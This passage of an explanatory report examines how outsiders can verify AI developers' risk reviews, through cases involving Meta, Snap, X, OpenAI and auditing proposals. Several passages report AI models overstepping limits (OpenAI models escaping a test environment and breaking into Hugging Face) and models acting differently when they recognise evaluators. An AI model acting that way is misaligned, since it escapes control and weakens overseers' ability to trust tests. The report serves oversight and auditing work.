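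An attendance list also can't show that everyone had a say. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a few members often dominate the discussion because of their authority, expertise or personality. One suggested remedy is to survey members regularly about whether they feel heard, which would give outsiders evidence that the minutes can't provide.

Boards' descriptions of their own work need the same caution. In a survey for *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia*, 23 of 26 boards (88%) said they evaluate whether risks are reasonable in relation to benefits. The American boards discussed this in only 43% of the recorded reviews that needed it. Practice may differ between the two countries, but an American board might well have given the same answer in a survey. Research on the subject also tends to measure what is easy to count. Of the 198 papers in *A Scoping Review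 of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, 74% assessed administrative processes and only seven studied the people who take part in research.

AI developers can often avoid ethics committees or choose between them. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, a 2026 interview study, covers 11 companies developing software to detect signs of illness in a person's voice. Two had not sought their own ethics review, and a founder of one was unfamiliar with the process. Of the nine that obtained a review, three used commercial or central boards, which the researchers think may deserve scrutiny because such boards offer faster approval. A company that can choose its reviewers can choose lenient ones, so an outsider should ask whether another board had already rejected the project.

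### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News, which carried the story in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, as having approved it.

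An outsider checking only the procedure might have been satisfied, because several departments had approved detailed written rules and one of the approvers had ethics in their job title. Better cryptography wouldn't have helped, since Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. But the content was so far from acceptable that no one would need a panel to judge it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that such conversations with children never should have been allowed.

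Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them, which it did after Reuters sent questions. A fuller statement in Fox News distinguishes the policies from hundreds of examples, notes and annotations in which teams were "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". This could be true, since long working documents collect odd comments. But the document also set detailed limits, including a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had thought about where those limits should be.

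Meta's explanation doesn't make the approval more convincing. If the approvers read the examples, they accepted something the company now disowns. If they approved only the general policies, their approval didn't cover the examples that showed staff how to apply them. An approval is much more informative if it names the version and sections each person read. Meta declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders couldn't confirm the correction. Stone said that other passages Reuters had flagged were unchanged.

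US Senator Josh Hawley soon asked Meta for the missing information. In a letter, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of the standards, as well as documents showing the "decision trail" for any changes: who decided, when and why, who was told, and what Meta then changed in its products.

A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general revealed some of the disagreement inside Meta. The filings include messages from early 2024 about Meta's companion chatbots, according to DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic chatbots with underage characters, and Meta's global safety head agreed that safety staff should push to block it. According to a meeting summary, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed".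 An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls without success.

Meta accuses the attorney general of cherry-picking, pointing out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic ones. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages, so readers have only other people's accounts of his views. It also isn't clear whether the people who approved the content standards had seen the safety staff's objections. The list of approvers gives no sign of the dispute, and the court filing includes only what one side in the lawsuit selected.

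Pressure from executives may leave even less of a written record. According to Common Dreams, which quotes the Reuters investigation, two people said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in meetings for introducing digital companions too cautiously. Meta had no comment.

Future review files may contain no human disagreement. A letter from the Office of US Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) cites internal Meta documents indicating that the company could automate up to 90% of its privacy and integrity risk assessments. Automation may work well for routine changes, and software might skip fewer questions than a tired committee would. But where reasonable people would disagree, a complete form wouldn't show that anybody had weighed the arguments.

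### Signs of influence, and how to stage them

A review that had influence should have changed the project. An outsider can look for altered designs, refusals, conditions the team met and recorded dissent, although a developer that knows this can stage any of them.

A design change is persuasive evidence of a proper review only if the team wanted the original design. Suppose the sepsis tool's developer had proposed letting the software send low-risk patients home without seeing a doctor, and the board had rejected this. The minutes would show a firm board protecting patients, even if the team had added the idea a week earlier to give the board something to remove. Genuine plans usually leave traces of earlier work, such as a prototype, a budget or a question to the hospital's lawyers. If the rejected feature appears only in the proposal to the board, the team may have included it just to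 have it rejected.

The number of changes is also a poor guide to a board's influence. The boards that Lidz and colleagues recorded questioned or requested changes to the consent arrangements in 88% of reviews, but often said nothing about whether the study was worth its risks. An outsider should ask which problem each change addressed and what the developer had to give up to make it.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a proper review when the company gives up a product it still wanted. A board can easily refuse a project that has already run out of money or failed its technical tests. An outsider should check whether people were still working on the project in the week before the refusal, and whether the same team later launched something similar under another name. Emails in which the board's staff talked a team out of a bad idea would be better evidence than a formal refusal of a project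 nobody wanted.

A developer can easily stage a condition by offering to do something it had already planned, letting the board require it, and reporting success a month later. The code history can expose this if it shows that the work started before the board met. A condition can also be new but trivial, like one more sentence in a user manual. Conditions that delayed a launch or removed a profitable feature are more convincing, and customers can often confirm them.

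Recorded dissent can also be for show. A chair can ask a member to play devil's advocate, or leave a harmless objection in the minutes and remove the serious one. Even sincere dissent shows only that someone was thinking, not that anyone with power listened. An outsider should look for a reply that addresses the objection, and for evidence that a decision-maker saw both. If interviews are possible, the dissenter is the best person to ask, with no manager in the room, whether the recorded objection is the one they made and whether anyone answered it.

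## What has happened when regulators, courts and researchers asked for the records?

Most of the AI records described so far reached outsiders because a company agreed to share them or a journalist obtained them. Regulators and courts can compel a company to hand them over, and researchers can count how many companies have published what a law requires. Few such demands have led to a formal finding about an AI developer, so it's important to distinguish between allegations, company responses and official decisions.

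### Snap's five assessments

In February 2023, Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK by May, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023).

UK law requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list its safeguards. If the risk would still be high with the safeguards, the company must consult the ICO before it starts.

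The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how long the ICO took to get Snap's assessment of My AI. The ICO met Snap on 20 April, the day after My AI became available to every UK user, and later asked informally for the assessment. Snap answered that the assessment was a "live document" and that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". On 19 May, the ICO issued a formal notice demanding every version. A week later, Snap sent one version, dated the day it was sent. Snap sent three earlier versions with redactions on 31 May, and full copies on 5 June after the ICO insisted.

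Snap said it had removed links to internal resources and reviews to protect its data security, and that nothing removed was material. The ICO also demanded the internal documents listed in the assessments. Snap later said these documents contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments, so by its own account, the versions it first handed over left out much of the reasoning.

| Version | Date | Timing | Risk left for users aged 13–17 |
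|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Three days before the launch for paying subscribers | High, "accepted" |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Six days before the launch for everyone | High, "accepted" |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | Day of the ICO's formal demand | High, "accepted" |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Day of Snap's first answer | High, "accepted" |
| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | Almost seven weeks after the ICO's provisional findings | Medium or lower |

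The dates quickly showed that Snap had assessed the risks three days before launch, but it took much longer to decide whether it had done so properly. In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that it had not, and criticised all four required parts of the assessment. Snap had rated each risk with single words such as "probable" and "high", without explaining them. In the first two versions, it wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for teenagers but listed no extra safeguards for them. In the weeks before the general launch, about 36% of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17.

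In the first three versions of its assessment, Snap relied on a notice in the app that told users not to share confidential or sensitive information. The ICO also found that Snap later removed this instruction from the notice and left it on a support page, despite evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. Anyone reading those three assessments would have had to check the app as well to discover the change.

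The ICO proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. Snap responded in writing and at a hearing, and produced a fifth version of the assessment. The new version gave reasons for each rating, described alternative safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected, and assessed the risks to teenagers separately. The ICO accepted it in May 2024.

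That acceptance was limited. Snap had concluded, for example, that people would if anything be more cautious about what they told My AI than about what they typed into a search engine. The ICO accepted this as evidence that Snap had considered the issue, but did not rule on whether the conclusion was reasonable. It also ruled only on the position on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch, and never made a final finding that the earlier versions had broken the law.

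There was also a dispute about how high Snap had believed the risk was. Its first four assessments recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, so it should have consulted the ICO before launch, but it hadn't. Snap told the ICO that "high" was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that the risk had been rated medium at meetings from 22 to 24 February, that somebody had recorded this incorrectly in the first version, and that the team had copied the error into the next three without noticing.

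The ICO accepted Snap's explanation, though it noted some inconsistency in Snap's account and remarked that the error had survived four versions of a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous". The same entry in four versions is weak evidence against a copying error, since a team that updates an old document will repeat its mistakes. But even an innocent mistake reflects badly on the review, because nobody corrected the most worrying rating in the file for three months. The ICO cited Snap's submissions and the executive's statement as evidence of what the February meetings decided, but minutes written that week would have been better evidence.

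The ICO closed the case without a penalty. It called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and said it would keep monitoring My AI (ICO, 2024).

### Grok's launch on X

The social network X built features of the chatbot Grok into its service. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, required X to assess the risks of any features with a critical impact on its risk profile and to send the European Commission a report before deploying them. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* lists this among the duties at issue in the investigation, and quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen condemning sexual deepfakes of women and children.

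On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended an existing investigation into how X recommends posts. The Commission made no finding against X in the announcement.

The Commission should find it unusually easy to decide whether X reported on time, because X was supposed to send the report to the Commission itself. Officials can check their own files for it and compare its date with the launch. They don't have to worry that X is withholding it, because a report they never received wouldn't satisfy the duty. X could still argue that a particular feature didn't have a critical impact and so needed no report. If X did send one, officials would also have to judge whether its assessment was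 good enough, as the ICO did with Snap.

### A count of Dutch government systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch government, asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They reported 433 systems, of which 167 were still experimental, according to *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The full Dutch version, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, adds that all 70 organisations replied and that 120 of the systems were in use.

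The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. These answers are self-reported, but a government body has little reason to deny doing an assessment that it did, so an admission that none exists is stronger evidence than a claim to have done one. The true share without a proper assessment may well be higher.

The risk ratings were less reliable. Most organisations' systems were labelled "minimal risk", and the auditors saw an incentive for organisations to choose low ratings. In slides about the audit, van Noordt (2024) quotes an organisation that had provisionally given relatively simple AI this label. It had yet to do the actual classification and wrote, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems". An outsider could not have told from the label alone that it was provisional.

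Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. Some of the experiments may not have belonged there, but a researcher sampling from the register could not have picked any of the other 95%. The Court of Audit's survey produced a better list than the register, though it still depended on organisations knowing which systems they had and agreeing on what counts as AI.

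A year later, in August 2025, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that progress on registration was still insufficient and that this left high-risk uses without adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

### New York's missing hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool in the job listing.

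The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, then divides it by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that a ratio below 0.80 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

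For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't conclude that employers without a report were breaking the law, because the law gives employers substantial discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or may be ignoring the law.

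The results in the 18 published reports may also be better than typical ones, because an employer whose audit went badly has more reason to decide that its tool is exempt. A duty to write down the reasons for claiming an exemption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would at least give a reviewer something to check.

New York State's Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law. The December 2025 audit found the enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly and its compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. These breaches are only possible ones, since the state auditors also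 had to decide which tools the law covered. The department has promised more active enforcement.

### Complaints against OpenAI under SB 53

Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, critics can check what a company does against what it said it would do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done this several times with OpenAI.

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards against misalignment because the company had classified the model as "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. The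 attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

OpenAI published a more specific document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said it would assess each new model in every category and assign it a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

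In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini reports that the published safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the newer models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, a serious gap given that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

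OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

Anyone can confirm from the published documents that the tiers are missing, but OpenAI may have assigned them internally. If it promised only to assign tiers, and not to publish them, it could answer much of the complaint with an internal record dated before each release. The Midas Project can show that the tiers weren't published, but it can't show that nobody assessed the risk because, unlike the attorney general, it can't demand the internal assessments.

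### What Alabama demanded

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident led to much broader demands for records. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, didn't apply to the incident, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers a mistake. Investigators therefore had to rely on other laws.

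Alabama used consumer protection law to demand records from OpenAI. The state's subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, cites one Alabama statute and no federal law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. OpenAI must describe the safety measures for the test and produce every document about them. It must also provide material on its policies for keeping tests safe, including any concerns that those policies were inadequate.

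Like METR's checklist for Anthropic, the instructions make it harder to leave something out without lying. OpenAI must supply earlier versions of each document, and a draft with one handwritten note counts as a separate document. If somebody has destroyed a document, the company must name the person and give the date, method and reason. If it withholds something as legally privileged, it must list the author, recipients, date and subject. If it has nothing that answers a request, it must say so in writing.

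Another request is for the names of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Those people might explain what the minutes leave out. But the request has no time limit and isn't confined to the July test. Employees who expect a state to collect their names may not raise their next concern.

KION reported that OpenAI said publicly it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report before publishing its findings. A technical report could explain what happened, but it would be OpenAI's own account, and Alabama had asked for the underlying records. As of 18 September, the company had not handed over everything the state wanted, according to Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Lawyers often negotiate over requests this broad, so an incomplete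 response at that stage doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything.

A coalition of state attorneys general had also requested information on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said in June, before the breakout, that it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). In late September, California served its own subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a formal investigation into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, including the one at Hugging Face. The subpoena demands evidence and does not rule on the Midas Project's complaints.

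### What the Musk trial left undecided

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders, claiming they had betrayed its charitable mission. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the three-week trial brought out emails, text messages and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Some of the evidence concerned whether OpenAI had reviewed a model before releasing it.

Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert witness, Schizer, to assume that this was true, and Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct. His answer was evidence about how a board should behave, not about what Altman did. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave much more direct evidence when she testified under oath about what Altman had,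 by her account, told her.

The court didn't rule on whether the model had needed a review. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. That verdict neither confirms nor refutes Murati's account. To settle the point, an outsider would still need the safety board's rules at the time, the lawyers' actual advice and the release log.

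### Missing, inadequate or insincere?

These cases test a plausible rule about what outsiders can prove. Under this rule, outsiders can easily show that an assessment is missing or late, but they need expert argument to show that it is inadequate, and usually need testimony or internal messages to show that it is insincere.

| Case | Missing or late? | Inadequate? | Insincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
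| Snap | No, the first version came before launch | Provisionally yes; ICO accepted the fifth version | Snap blamed an error, and the ICO agreed |
| X and Grok | Opened for investigation | Opened for investigation | Not part of the announcement |
| Dutch government | Yes, for more than half of systems | Few formal assessments to judge | One organisation said its labels were provisional |
| New York employers | Few published reports, but duty often unclear | Not settled by counting reports | Not tested |
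| OpenAI and SB 53 | No published tiers; breach alleged | Disputed | Not tested |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Alleged, with no ruling | Not tested | Testimony against Altman, with no ruling |

The rule is right that gaps are easy to see. Students could count New York's missing reports without special powers, and anyone can look for OpenAI's tiers. But a gap is a breach only if the company was required to fill it, and people often dispute whether it was. New York employers can decide that their tools are exempt, X could dispute whether a feature had a critical impact, and Altman allegedly said that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. A missing record is easiest to prosecute when the company can't decide for itself whether the law or framework applies.

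Reviewers also have to look carefully. City and state reviewers in New York examined the same 32 companies and reported very different numbers of gaps, so an official check can miss even obvious ones.

Snap's case mostly supports the second part of the rule. The investigation took 11 months from opening to final decision, including a hearing and detailed arguments about what the law required. Still, a careful reader with no training in data protection could have noticed some of the weaknesses, such as a one-word rating with no reason given, or a special risk to teenagers with no special safeguard.

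The rule works least well for insincerity. The messages about Meta's chatbots, which came out in New Mexico's lawsuit, fit it well, because they revealed objections that the list of approvers didn't show. In Snap's case, however, testimony helped the company by persuading the ICO that Snap's real view of the risk was more favourable than the one it had written down four times. The Dutch organisation with provisional labels breaks the rule in another way, because it told the auditors when they asked that its ratings weren't its considered judgement, so no court or leak was needed to reveal this.

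### Which companies nobody investigated

The investigated companies aren't a random sample. The ICO looked at a popular chatbot with many teenage users, Alabama and California demanded records from OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Musk had his own reasons to sue. The Dutch audit is the best guide to how common missing assessments are, because all 70 organisations had to account for their systems even if nothing had gone wrong. But it covers government bodies that mostly use a few AI systems each, so its figures can't be applied to the companies that train the most powerful models.

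The lack of an investigation is weak evidence that a company's records are in order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers review their models properly, and that investigators look into 5% of those developers and 20% of the rest. Learning that nobody has investigated a particular developer should then raise an outsider's confidence that it does proper reviews from 50% to only 54%.

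Specific promises also attract complaints. OpenAI named four risk categories and three tiers, so the Midas Project could identify what was missing. A developer with a vaguer framework might have assessed loss of control no better and avoided a complaint.

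## What has to be added to documents, and who can be trusted to check?

The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had published no risk tiers, but it couldn't ask OpenAI's staff whether they had assigned any. Many gaps in development records can't be filled from documents alone. An honest employee could fill some of them quickly, while others require a new test or a look at the original data. These checks take more work than requesting another document, and a company that wants to mislead can interfere with any of them.

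### Talking to the people behind the file

Private interviews can reveal what people understood, why they agreed and what they left out of the minutes, such as a second objection from the specialist on the sepsis board. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with 48 authors, recommends that auditors interview staff in several departments to learn how a company makes decisions in practice, which may differ from its written policy. Miles Brundage led both this proposal and the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

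A company can spoil interviews by choosing who takes part, coaching them or putting a manager in the room. Honest people also misremember, especially once they have heard the official account a few times. The auditor should therefore choose interviewees from a full staff list, ask several people the same question separately, and ask for details that the records can confirm.

Auditors may not be free to publish what they hear. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would carry out assessments inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, and an attestation means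 the company has formally confirmed a statement. But OpenAI has the least reason to attest to testimony that contradicts its own account, which is what an outsider most needs to hear. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know what was left out.

Whistleblowers can tell an auditor about things the auditor never thought to ask about, such as a test that nobody logged. The chance that somebody speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 88% if 20 people know (1 − 0.9²⁰), but 27% if only three do. The true chances may be lower, because people who see their colleagues keep quiet tend to do the same.

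*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protected reporting channels and bounties for employees who reveal problems such as computing power the company hasn't accounted for. A bounty compensates people for risking their careers, but it could also attract exaggerated claims, so auditors would still need to check each one. Legal protection is less reassuring to an employee when so few people knew the secret that the company can guess who told. A lack of reports proves little, because employees may know about a whistleblowing system and not use it, as happened at Nissan.

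### Going back to the original data

An auditor with access to the code and original logs can check whether a summary is faithful and whether engineers built what the board required. The sepsis board wanted a nurse to see everyone aged 80 or over. If the code selects only patients over 80, it leaves out every 80-year-old, and only someone who reads the code or tests it with an 80-year-old patient's data will notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason.

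Giving auditors more documents doesn't always help. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". At one document a minute, one person would need more than eight working years to read a million. AI can search them far faster, which weakens Chiodo's point a little, but an engineer can identify the few that matter and explain gaps in them, such as a log that stops in March.

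Repeating tests shows whether a reported result was real. Auditors usually have time to repeat only a sample, so they can miss a few bad results. If a developer ran 100 tests and reported a lucky result for five of them, an auditor who repeats ten chosen at random has only a 42% chance of repeating any of those five.

An auditor also has to allow for chance. The sepsis tool misplaced 10 of 2,000 patients. Even if its true error rate is exactly 0.5%, it would misplace 14 or more in a new set of 2,000 about one time in seven. A second result of 14 therefore would not be a reason to suspect the developer, but 30 would.

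It is better to repeat a test on new cases, because reusing the original ones also repeats the test's flaws. The developer shouldn't see the new cases beforehand. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Manheim and colleagues argue that such access can invalidate a test even if nobody trains a model on it, because a company can still choose the model that does best.

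Checking AI models is also difficult because they may behave differently when the user appears to be an expert. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that with employees of AI labs, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do so visibly. A company's staff could therefore test a model honestly and still find it more careful than its customers would.

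Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior in ordinary use, when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both deliberate tests, which can set up rare dangerous situations, and samples of ordinary use, which can show whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

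### Watching the work

An auditor who observes meetings can see what minutes often leave out. In the sepsis board's meeting, an auditor would notice that the board spent 40 minutes on the wording of a notice and two on whether the tool was worth its risks. At the higher assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors would review major decisions as the company makes them, including releases and exceptions to safety rules. But an observer who sees the board overlook something must choose between speaking up, which makes them part of the review they have to judge, and staying silent, which may let a bad decision go ahead.

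Embedded evaluators go further and work inside the company for weeks or months. The best argument for this is that they can test models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test couldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke in much earlier in development. It also reveals little about how a company uses its models internally, or whether its monitors cover all of them. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. Seven weeks later, it announced its pilot with OpenAI.

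The four organisations in that pilot have different jobs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public can't rely on it as they could on an independent report.

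In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, and OpenAI gives each team access according to what its assessment needs. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but a team that can see only what its agreed question requires is less likely to find an unexpected problem.

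Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. An outsider should therefore look for a release that the company delayed or changed because of their findings.

### Four levels of assurance

How many of these additions an auditor needs depends on how much the auditor is willing to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

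| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited; a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Most of what the company states; that its documents match its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate; months | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety cases, records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
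| AAL-3, high; several years | All models, training data and safety decisions; any relevant employee; messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high; continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

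AAL-1 is weaker than the word "audit" suggests. It can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or a glaring conflict between a company's policy and its documents, but not a gap between those documents and what staff do. If a developer stated that a model "passed a risk and ethics review", an AAL-1 auditor could confirm that the paperwork existed but would learn little about the review itself.

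At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They might report that they repeated the company's tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". They could catch carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas they examined, but would probably miss a secret training run or a long-running effort to hide something.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their reasons are largely practical. Evaluators had already run early pilots of AAL-1, and the authors expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of 2026. If governments demanded more than auditors could deliver, some auditors would cut corners. METR's autumn investigation at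 Anthropic had some of the access of an AAL-2 audit, but it concentrated on a single question, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's wider safety practices.

At the two upper levels, auditors have to show that nothing important is missing, which is much harder than checking what is there. Somebody can switch off a safeguard in seconds, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, and they don't yet have good tools for this. They would also need constant monitoring, because a correct conclusion can be out of date a day later. The details that would most reassure outsiders are often those a company has the most reason to keep secret.

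In January, the authors thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype from November, has since made one part of the task more practical: it can prove which model answered a customer, but not which other models a company is running.

### Can someone with a desk there stay independent?

Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need people, but he doesn't want them to work alongside those people every day. Auditors who get a badge and a desk also "go to staff drinks nights on Friday night", he told Krywko, and soon find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

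Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

Friendship doesn't prove bias, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. US regulators also place inspectors at nuclear plants. These supervisors and inspectors can make friends at work too, but they have legal authority, and a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the results. An AI company that lets evaluators in voluntarily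 can decline to renew the arrangement.

Under Anthropic's published criteria, its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets much of this standard, since its autumn assessment was unpaid apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but METR can't do the work without Anthropic's cooperation.

Chiodo's two demands are compatible if different people do the two jobs. A team inside the company could collect evidence and interview staff, while colleagues who have never worked there write the conclusions. The second group might misread some of the evidence because it would understand the company less well, but it would also find it much easier to give a verdict of "inadequate".

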